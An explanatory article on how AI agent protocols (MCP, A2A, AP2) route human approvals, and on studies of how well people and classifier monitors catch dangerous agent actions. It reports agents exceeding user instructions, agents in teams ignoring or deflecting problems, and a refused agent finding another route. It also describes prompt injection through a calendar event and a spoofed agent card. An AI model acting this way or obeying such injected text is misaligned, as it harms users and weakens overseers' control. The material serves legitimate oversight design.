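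Unreliable hints still have some value. A company could run a program that checks each call against several sources, such as the hint, the server's owner and the user's permissions, so that one wrong hint would do less damage. A hint can also spare people prompts for harmless tools, while a sandbox limits what a mislabelled tool can do. The maintainers similarly advise client makers to use annotations to improve what the user sees, but to rely on other controls for guarantees.

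### Risk from combined tools

Even accurate hints describe one tool at a time. The maintainers borrow the idea of a "lethal trifecta" from the software developer Simon Willison, who pointed out that data theft becomes possible when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email.

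Researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a calendar server and a tool that runs code. They put instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event, which the model could read through the calendar server and carry out with the code tool. A user who had installed the two separately could have judged each reasonable. An agent with a built-in command line has the same weakness, but MCP makes it easy to combine tools from several makers in one session.

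The four hints only partly reveal the danger. A tool that reads a company's salary file supplies the private data, yet it could accurately be labeled read-only and closed to the outside world, which would make it look like the safest tool on the list. A web search tool and an email tool would both be labeled open-world, although the first mainly brings untrusted text in and the second can send secrets out.

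A client could record whether a session has touched private data and whether it has read outside content, and once both are true, require the user's approval for any call that could send something out. The user would then get a few prompts when they matter most. Asking about each dangerous combination of three tools would not work, because there could be too many. A hypothetical session with five tools that read private data, four that bring in outside content and three that can send messages would have 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 of them.

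The client would need to know which group each tool belongs to, which is one argument for new annotations. If it used openWorldHint with its cautious default, it would treat every tool without annotations as a source of outside content, and most sessions would reach the strict stage almost immediately.

### Two camps and six proposals

The maintainers divide MCP's users into two groups. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies that adopt MCP for their staff want more annotations than exist now. In March, no client let users filter tools by their annotations. The closest equivalent was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on.

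A sandbox works even if every hint is wrong, but it doesn't distinguish the files worth keeping from the others in the shared folder. An agent allowed to delete old files there can also delete the wrong ones. More annotations could help a client ask the user about the right deletions, but only if server developers fill them in, and many don't fill in the existing four.

The March post listed five open proposals. Two were drafts. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote the one on trust and sensitivity after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. The other was a broad set of annotations for company oversight and user interfaces. The remaining three were still at the earlier "proposal" stage, and each was for a single hint: unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint.

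The count had reached six by 20 April, when the maintainers set up an interest group on the subject. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* puts four draft proposals on the group's agenda. They include the two earlier drafts, a proposal for checks before a tool runs, and one for stating which models suit a tool. The group can only make recommendations. The July revision added no new behavioural hint.

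The group is also considering whether annotations should change from one call to the next. At present, "delete_files" has the same destructiveHint whether the model has selected one temporary file or the entire shared folder. To treat those two calls differently, a client has to work out the difference from the file names or show the names to the user.

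## What becomes of an approval request that passes through several agents?

An MCP client can show its user the names of the files it is about to delete because the user normally uses the client directly. When one agent hands work to another, there may be several programs, run by several companies, between the agent about to do something risky and anyone who could approve it. The request for approval then has to pass through the agents in between.

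Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent hand a task to another and follow its progress. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026). The agent that receives a task doesn't have to reveal its plans, memory or tools, so the sender learns of a risky step in advance only if the receiving agent reports it.

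### Cards, tasks and messages

An agent describes itself in an agent card, a file that gives its name, skills, address and the ways to log in. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires each skill to have a name, a description and tags, and lets it list the permissions a caller must have. The card has no field for whether the agent asks before it does something destructive, and A2A has no counterpart to MCP's destructive hint. A developer can put this information in the description or define an extension, which is an optional addition to the standard.

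A card may also have a digital signature, which shows that the holder of a particular key published it and that nobody has altered it since. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare describes an attack that uses a false card identical to a trusted one except for the address. An orchestrator that didn't check the signature would send its work to the impostor, and might later help it get an approval.

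The work is a task, which has an identifier and a status and may also have a history and outputs. The agents exchange messages about it, which contain text, files or structured data. Four of a task's nine states are final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. Two others are interrupted states, in which the task waits for something from outside.

The "input required" state is for missing information. In the specification's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight but doesn't name any cities. The agent puts the task into this state and asks where the user wants to fly from and to. The client then replies with a message that has the same task identifier. An agent could also use this state to ask which of two towns called Springfield the user meant.

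The second, "authorization required", is for missing permission. The specification's two examples are an access token for another service and a person's approval before a destructive action. But its list of states defines this one as "authentication is required to proceed", and Google Cloud's *REST Resource* repeats the definition. Authentication establishes who somebody is, which is different from permission to restart a server. A developer who read only the list could reasonably build a login page for this state and no approval screen.

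An agent can also ask "Shall I restart it?" as a request for input and get the answer as ordinary text. Two agents from different makers could therefore put the same question into different states, and the authorization rules would apply to only one of those states.

### A restart, from request to approval

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) has an example that fits A2A well. AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, so it has an interest in pointing out what A2A lacks, but it reads the specification carefully. In the example, an on-call engineer asks an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among others, to find out why a shop's checkout has slowed down and to fix it if that is safe. The orchestrator opens task A for the engineer and delegates the diagnosis to a specialist agent, which opens task B. The specialist finds that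 restarting the payment service would solve the problem.

| Step | Message, abridged | Task A (orchestrator) | Task B (specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer's program to orchestrator. Role: user. Text: find the cause of the slow checkout and fix it if safe | Working | None yet |
| 2 | Orchestrator to specialist. Role: user. Text: diagnose and repair the checkout | Working | Working |
| 3 | Specialist to orchestrator. Role: agent. Text: "Restarting payments-api in production requires approval." | Working | Authorization required |
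| 4 | Orchestrator to engineer's program. Role: agent. Text: the orchestrator's own account of the request | Authorization required | Authorization required |
| 5 | No A2A message. The engineer approves on a web page, and the specialist receives a credential | Authorization required | Working |
| 6 | Specialist to orchestrator. Role: agent. Text: restart finished | Working | Completed |
| 7 | Orchestrator to engineer's program. Role: agent. Text: checkout repaired | Completed | Completed |

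The request normally travels up without much trouble. By default, a call that sends a message doesn't return until the task is finished or interrupted, so the orchestrator receives notice of the pause at step 3 in the response to its own call. If it had asked for an immediate return, which is sensible for long jobs, it would have to check the task regularly, subscribe to updates or register an address for notifications. An orchestrator that did none of these could leave the task paused all night. The rules for authorization set no time limit and no default action if nobody responds, so the payment service would stay as it was and customers would keep waiting at the checkout.

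At step 4 the orchestrator writes its own explanation. It should explain what needs authorization, but the specification doesn't require it to copy the specialist's words. "Restarting payments-api in production" could become "applying the checkout fix", and an engineer who would have asked about payments in progress might approve without asking. In a longer chain, more agents could shorten the text while still conforming to the standard.

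The answer can return by a different route from the one the request took. Agents must arrange to receive credentials outside the A2A messages unless the parties have agreed otherwise, because a credential passed from agent to agent is exposed to every agent along the way. The specialist can therefore resume at step 5 as soon as its credential arrives, while the orchestrator still treats every task as waiting. The specification warns about this and recommends that clients keep following a paused task.

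A refusal goes back down through the orchestrator as a message. MCP's elicitation has separate responses for declining and cancelling, but A2A has no field for "no", so the specialist must work out from the text that the engineer refused. A2A's "rejected" state means that the agent has decided not to perform the task, so it can't be used to record the engineer's refusal.

If the restart loses some payments, the company may want to know what the engineer approved. The specialist's explanation was a message attached to the status of task B, and the agent handling a task determines which messages stay in the task's history. The record may therefore show that the task paused and resumed, but not the wording that someone approved.

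### What the approval covers

Even a well-kept record would not show how much the engineer had allowed. According to a passage AGNTCY quotes from the specification's working draft, A2A does not define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of an approval. The agent's maker, the credential's issuer or an extension has to define these.

In the example, the scope could be one restart of one service, or any action the specialist thinks will speed up the checkout. The approval could be valid for five minutes or until somebody deletes the credential. If the engineer learns a minute later that a colleague has started a large refund run, A2A has no message for withdrawing the approval. The engineer can ask to cancel task A, but cancellation may fail, and as described it covers only the task named in the request. The orchestrator is left to stop task B, and the credential might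 stay valid after both tasks have ended.

A2A messages have no standard field that names the requested operation. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 messages, lists these fields: identifiers, the sender's role, the content, extra data, extensions and references to other tasks. An MCP call to "delete_files" contains the tool's name, so a company can write a rule about that name. A2A skill names appear on the agent card, but a request has no field for them. A specialist agent that receives "diagnose and repair the checkout" has to infer whether the orchestrator is requesting a restart, and so does any security program that checks messages between the two.

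This vagueness is partly deliberate. Agents' skills can range from planning a route to running a company's servers, so a fixed list of operations would soon be out of date. Companies also have their own permission systems, which a messaging standard could hardly replace. a2aproject's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) is an experimental add-on to A2A, and others could define more. But if companies use different extensions, one company's agents may be unable to interpret an approval that another's can interpret precisely.

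### Why one yes doesn't cover the next message

Under the same draft passage, an agent must not treat the move into "authorization required" as permission for anything, or assume that a credential it obtained there covers later messages on the same task. The maker, the issuer or an extension can widen that coverage, but only explicitly.

The first prohibition guards against the simple programming mistake of treating any reply as approval. Clients can also send messages to a paused task to negotiate, correct or reject the request. If the specialist's software resumed after any reply, the orchestrator would trigger the restart just by asking "How long would the restart take?"

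The second matters because a task can go on after the step that somebody approved. At 14:22 the payment service is barely working, so a restart disrupts little. At 17:00 it works well and hundreds of people are paying, and the orchestrator sends another message under the same task identifier: "Checkout is slowing down again, please fix it." A restart now would interrupt those payments. If the first approval covered the whole task, the engineer would have agreed to the second restart before there was any reason for it.

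The obvious drawback is more requests. A specialist that has to restart 12 servers one after another could interrupt the engineer 12 times, and by the fifth request the engineer might no longer be reading them. It would be better to have a single approval, valid until 15:00, for restarting each of the 12 servers once. The draft allows such an approval, but A2A doesn't provide a format for expressing it.

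The working draft also protects less than a released version would. Version 1.0 leaves an agent's authorization logic to its maker, and products built to it may predate these proposed prohibitions.

### The "user" may be a program

In step 2, the orchestrator's message has the role "user", although the orchestrator is software. In A2A, this role means only that the client sent the message to the server. A log of task B could contain "user: go ahead" even if no person saw the request.

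The specification openly allows an approval request to be settled without a human. A client that receives a request for authorization can pass it up the chain, contact "another human, agent, or service", or satisfy the request itself. An orchestrator that already held a credential for the production servers could supply it immediately, and the engineer would learn about the restart at step 7 or not at all. AGNTCY describes the request as travelling until it reaches "something, ultimately someone, that can decide". It is right about "something", but the specification does not require the chain to end with a person.

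Automatic approval is often reasonable. A company might let its orchestrator approve restarts of test servers and send only production restarts to an engineer. But the specialist can't distinguish automatic approval from human approval, so a maker who wants a human to agree can't rely on A2A's own fields to ensure that one did.

The orchestrator's credentials also don't show who first asked for the work. For a restart, the specialist may need to know whether the request began with the on-call engineer or with an intern. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), engineers at Eon, a data company, say they would choose A2A again, but they found that it did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer.

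### What a shopper signs

Payments need firmer evidence, because a bank must decide who pays if a customer disputes a purchase. Ghumare notes that payment authorization runs alongside A2A, not inside it. Google announced one protocol for this, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a shopper has allowed. The details here come from version 0.1, and later versions may have changed some names and fields.

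If the shopper is present, the agent assembles a cart. The shop signs it, which commits the shop to those goods at that price. The shopper then sees the final cart on a trusted screen and signs it with a key stored on a phone or other device, usually after providing a fingerprint or PIN. Changing the price or swapping an item afterwards would invalidate the signatures.

A shopper who will be absent when the cart is ready signs an intent mandate in advance. The mandate contains an expiry time and a description of the purchase in ordinary language, which the agent writes and the shopper confirms. It can also restrict the agent to certain shops or products. Another field sets whether the shopper must confirm the final cart. Confirmation is required by default, and the agent may buy without it only if the shopper has signed the mandate.

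The defaults for the other limits are looser. Without a list of shops, the agent may use any suitable one, and without a list of products, it may buy any product that fits the description. A shopper who signs "a train ticket to Edinburgh on Friday, under £60" might get a £59 ticket for a 5:10 am train with two changes, which is within every limit they signed.

| Signature | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
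|---|---|---|
| The shop's, on the cart | The shop offered these goods at this price | That the shopper wants them |
| The shopper's, on the final cart | The holder of the shopper's key approved this purchase | That the shopper read the cart |
| The shopper's, on an intent mandate | The holder of the key set these limits beforehand | That the shopper would have chosen this purchase |

Through a separate payment mandate, the bank and the card network learn that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present. A bank could then treat the early train ticket more cautiously than one the shopper had approved on screen. AP2 is unusual among agent standards in having a place to record whether a person was present. That record is only as reliable as the software that fills it in and the device that protects the key, but an A2A approval has no place for one.

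Something similar would work for the payment service. The engineer could sign "restart payments-api once, before 14:45", and the server could refuse anything else. Most of what agents do is harder to approve this way, because "repair the checkout" has no specific details to sign, like a cart's goods and total, until the specialist has made its diagnosis.

### Handing over less authority

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind examined several of these protocols in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026). They treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work, and they found each protocol incomplete by that measure.

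- MCP gives access to tools but has no layer of policy for long chains of delegation. An agent that may use a tool can generally use all of it, when the job might need only part.
- A2A lets an agent mark a task as completed without a standard way to attach proof. It also has no structured step in which two agents agree on scope, cost and liability before the work begins.
- AP2 provides good evidence that a shopper authorized a payment, but it doesn't check the quality of the work that the payment is for, or hold the money back until somebody has.

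The criticism of A2A still applies to version 1.0, which came out the following month. A task's outputs are optional, so the specialist could report "completed" with no evidence that the payment service was running again. If the service was still down, the orchestrator would probably pass on the report anyway, and the engineer would learn of the outage from customers.

The proposed remedy for long chains is a credential that each agent can narrow before passing it on. Suppose the orchestrator can read every log and restart every service. It might give the specialist a credential that can only read the checkout logs and restart the payment service. If the specialist then called a third agent to read the logs, it could first remove the right to restart the payment service. No agent could restore a right that an earlier one had removed, so a mistake far down the chain would do less damage even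 if no agent asked for approval.

The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it experimentally. Narrow credentials also require the orchestrator to predict what the specialist will need. If they are too narrow, the specialist has to request more, and the engineer gets another approval request. Still, an extra request seems better than saving time on permissions by giving an agent the ability to restart the whole shop.

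### When no agent asks

In the restart example, the orchestrator and the engineer can refuse the restart only if the specialist pauses at step 3 to ask. *Aligning AI Teams*, a study by Srinivasan and colleagues of agents on software and consulting tasks, gives a reason to worry that it might not. The study found that teams could act less safely than a single agent, and that much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or deflected them.

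This could happen in the delegation chain. The specialist might treat the orchestrator's repair request as a sign that a restart had already been cleared, while the orchestrator relied on the specialist to ask if there were any danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single agent notices and reports a dangerous step 80% of the time. Three agents working independently at that rate would catch 1 − 0.2³, or more than 99%, of dangerous steps. But if each relied on the others and caught only 30%, the three together would catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, which is less safe than using one agent.

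Srinivasan and colleagues found that naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, while group chats and mutual critique did not. In A2A, an orchestrator could do either in the text of its first message, for example by making the specialist responsible for stopping before any restart. The finding may not transfer fully to agents from different companies, which share less and may have conflicting instructions, but the measure adds only one sentence to the message.

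A check at the payment service wouldn't depend on any agent's caution. IETF's *Txn Challenge* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, describes such a check. When a protected service receives a request, it can require evidence of authorization. A separate authorization server then applies the organization's policy, obtains any approval the policy requires, and only then issues an access token. One of the draft's examples is approval for a production deployment, which is similar to the restart.

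With such a check, a specialist that failed to request approval would get no token. The company would have to decide beforehand which operations need approval and block other ways of performing them. If the specialist could also log in to the machine and stop the program from the command line, the payment service could not require approval.

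## Does the person who receives the request really decide?

A payment service that can't restart without approval can ensure that a request reaches an engineer, but it can't make the engineer read it. Most of the evidence on what people do with such requests comes from coding agents, because these agents request approval often and their makers can count the answers.

### How often people say yes

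Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Those rates would be high even if everyone read every prompt, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is probably routine. If 990 of 1,000 prompts are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 99% of the prompts, and a user who never reads them approves 100%. The approval rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether users read the prompts.

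The later post includes a more informative comparison, in which users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission prompts. The plan rejections show that users are willing to refuse an agent. But people also reject plans because they would rather build the feature another way, so a difference in vigilance doesn't fully explain the gap.

Many users arrange not to be asked. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative,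 for example because it showed a command to run a setup script without showing what the script would do.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may therefore be watching the agent and intervening instead of approving each step. But people who dislike the product rarely reach 750 sessions, and manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the difference in automatic approval may come from users changing a setting they never wanted.

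A user who approves every prompt may also be checking the work at another point. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, describes how they set limits and draft plans before the agent starts and review its output after it finishes.

Phones and browsers had the same problem earlier. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions list when installing an app. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, but about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. People do heed some warnings, depending largely on the warning's design and subject.

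### What people catch

An experimenter can measure attention directly only by planting a request that people should refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

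The 13.6% figure is concerning even though the test had limitations. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. A developer with years of work on the disk would probably be more careful. The drop from 17% to 5% may also be partly due to which testers reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly see more of them. Anthropic was also comparing manual review with its own product.

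People did much better in an experiment with plainer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven. The prompts described each action in everyday language, and unwanted actions were common, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome.

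Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of looking for evidence against it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested a similar tendency in 36 programmers, who each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

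Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

Better displays don't reliably solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their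 overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, an accuracy gain could have gone undetected.

People can also stop an agent without understanding what is wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervising a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks than when they browsed alone. But they noticed fewer of the designs and often ended a task only because the agent had done something unexpected.

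Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that the usual step-by-step displays create "an illusion of accountability". Ben Green had made a broader argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect. Green argues that the requirement lets an agency justify adopting a faulty system because a person is watching, and shifts the blame to that person when the system fails. Green proposes that agencies justify using the algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before relying on it.

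The agent experiments support Green's worry about untested oversight. They give less support to the idea that people can't check, since catch rates range from 5% to 60% depending on the request and the setting. An approval step could be useful in one product and almost useless in another, so Green's demand for evidence in each case seems sensible.

### Twenty agents and one reviewer

The time a reviewer has for each request depends on how many arrive. The number of reviewers needed is the number of requests per hour times the seconds each review takes, divided by 3,600. If 20 agents each send 12 requests an hour and each review takes 20 seconds, the work requires 240 × 20 ÷ 3,600, or about 1.33 reviewers.

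That figure assumes that reviewers never pause and requests arrive evenly, so two reviewers would be a realistic minimum. At full speed, each could reach 50 requests in about 17 minutes. By their 50th request, Anthropic's testers were refusing only about one dangerous command in twenty.

If a filter passes on only a tenth of the requests, the work requires only 0.13 people. One reviewer could then spend two minutes on each of the 24 hourly requests and have 12 minutes left. But the filter now determines which requests count as important, just as a fusion node determines which detections become alerts, and the reviewer cannot know about a dangerous request among the other 216.

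### What a better request can change

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the content of a request. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

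The researchers assigned 20 volunteers to each of four versions of the approval request. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The last column of the table shows the result of the load formula for 240 requests an hour, using the median review times.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
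| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.09 |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.56 |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 2.57 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 2.21 |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, saved time compared with showing the log. It also seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so there may be no real difference. The statement also has to be correct. The researchers' monitoring software detected 89% of violations in a separate test, and a reviewer who relied on its summaries would have little chance of noticing the rest.

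The table also helps to judge a filter. A reviewer who sees every request in its short form refuses 45% of the unsafe ones. If a filter instead forwards 80% of the unsafe requests, and the reviewer sees the fullest version and refuses 76% of those, the reviewer stops about 61% of all unsafe requests with far less work. The advantage disappears if the filter forwards fewer than about 59% of the unsafe requests. Real reviewers would probably do worse in both cases, because unsafe requests are much rarer in real work than in the experiment.

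Grouping requests can also reduce the load, but with mixed results. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but these participants blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than those asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

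So fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel that the matter was under control, but the experiment can't show this, because the conditions differed in several ways and Yan assigned some participants to the rules group without randomising. Approving a whole plan looks more promising. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four approaches with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based approaches, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such an action once they could see it. The system for MCP in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) groups actions more narrowly, reusing an approval only while the tool and its inputs stay within set limits.

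Asking the reviewer for a reason should slow down reflexive clicking. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary AI advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first, for instance by deciding before they saw the recommendation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which may explain why products rarely use them. But writing a reason is a different task, and a reviewer with 240 requests an hour might soon start pasting in a stock reason.

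Prefilled answers have the opposite effect. In *Threshold based HITL in MCP*, a security researcher's demonstration, a server pauses on the fourth call to a tool and sends the user a form with the "Approve" box already checked. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Yan compared prefilled and empty boxes, so the size of the effect on agent approvals is unclear, but an empty box is worth using anyway because it adds only one click for the user.

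Evidence that allowing more time helps is only suggestive. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study made fewer unsafe approvals with the consequence statement than with the log, despite spending less time, so having something useful to read matters more than having more time. People will not necessarily use the extra material. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) felt that following an agent's reasoning too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

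### When a second model answers

Faced with these numbers, Anthropic and OpenAI now let a model answer many requests that used to go to the user. In Claude Code this is called auto mode, and interactive sessions on every plan start in it from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. After a block, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, decisions return to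 the human.

The classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's 1,053 testers faced, while the testers refused 143. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, so using both in sequence would have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, the classifier let 17% through, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the classifier does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

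OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and must ask before it does anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that answers these requests. In the paper's illustration of use inside OpenAI, 10,000 actions produced 720 requests. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found another way in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. At 20 seconds per request, a person would have needed four hours to answer all 720, compared with one minute for the three that reached the user.

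The reviewing agent approves more often than Claude Code's users do, at a rate of 99%, but in synthetic tests it refused about 90% of actions that exceeded the user's instructions. This is another reason not to judge a reviewer by its approval rate.

The case for such reviewers is strong where the alternative is a tired person or no check at all. Trębacz and colleagues point out that constant prompts drive users to switch the sandbox off. But the reviewer considers only requests to leave the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues do not claim it protects against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. The reviewer and the agent are also models from the same company, so they may miss the same problems.

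Automatic review also changes what "approved" means. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the sandbox's limits do stay the same. But according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex always requests approval for an MCP tool whose annotations mark it as destructive, and the auto-review page lists requests triggered by annotations among those the reviewing agent can answer. A server's maker who labels a tool destructive so that a person will review it may therefore get a second model instead. MCP allows this because its advice to keep a human in the loop is only a SHOULD.

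The reviewing model also has to work out what the user has already agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier detected the danger but mistook an earlier remark for consent. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Delegation makes the problem worse because, as in A2A, an orchestrator's instruction looks like a user's message to the subordinate agent. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the orchestrator hands over the work, while the classifier can still distinguish the orchestrator's ideas from the user's.

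In Codex, a person's explicit approval doesn't always decide whether an action goes ahead. A user can select an action that the reviewer refused and approve it for one retry, but the retry goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer treats the approval as evidence and may refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. This protects a company from an employee who approves actions too quickly.

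Software can also send a refusal that no person chose. The developer's guide *MCP Elicitations in Codex CLI* describes a setting that makes Codex answer an MCP server's question with "decline", the reply for an explicit no, without showing the question to anyone. This suits unattended automated jobs. The guide's sample server responds to any reply other than "accept" with the message "Deployment cancelled by user", even if no user saw the question.

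## Who writes these standards, and do laws reach them?

A message such as "Deployment cancelled by user" would be less likely to mislead if each reply had a field showing whether a person or a program had answered. SAPIENT, MCP and A2A have no such field. Anyone who wanted one would have to persuade each standard's maintainers, most of whom work for the companies that make the products or the governments that buy them.

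### The people who can change a field

For SAPIENT, the proposal would go to the SAPIENT Standardisation Sub-Committee, which Dstl runs. Dstl and industry use it to work through technical changes before publication, according to *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*. An earlier body, the SAPIENT Interface Management Panel, approved version 5 of the interface document in 2020, according to Marshall and colleagues. Anyone may join the current committee, but members receive no funding, so a control-room guard would probably have to attend in their own time, while a radar company can treat the meetings as product development.

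BSI owns the published text, and its procedures govern new versions. Under the rules in BSI (2022), BSI sets up and manages an advisory group for each standard in its quick-to-produce Flex series. Dstl's *SAPIENT Proto Files* names the 14 members of the group for the first edition. Dstl provided the lead author, and most of the other members were defence suppliers, such as Leonardo, MBDA and QinetiQ. A member called Defence UAS Capabilities may have represented military users, but the list includes no organisation of operators and none for people who live near a protected site.

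Companies then certify their own products against the standard, according to sUAS News. If the new field were optional, a company could ignore it and its product would still comply.

Each allied country makes its own decision about each British version. *NATO to adopt SAPIENT as C-UAS standard* (Savage, 2023) reported a plan for 14 countries to approve SAPIENT as a NATO standardisation agreement. NATO has since chosen a voluntary recommendation instead. But in a Defence Online article (2026), a supplier describes the recommendation as creating "a de facto requirement" across allied procurement. The supplier has an interest in that being true, though a company hoping to sell to several allied forces would have little reason to build to another standard.

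In the United States, the armed services control many of the equivalent standards, such as the Air Force's UCI messages and its reference architecture for uncrewed jets. A pilot who wanted a standard to define "approved" more clearly would have to persuade the service that controls it. Outsiders can hardly propose changes to a restricted standard such as the one for Link 16 messages.

MCP has a more public process. Changes start as written proposals, and a group of core maintainers meets every two weeks to vote on them. But two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the other core maintainers. Model Context Protocol's governance page compares their role to that of a "Benevolent Dictator for Life". Under its rules, they are expected to explain their reasoning publicly, and seats go to individuals, not companies.

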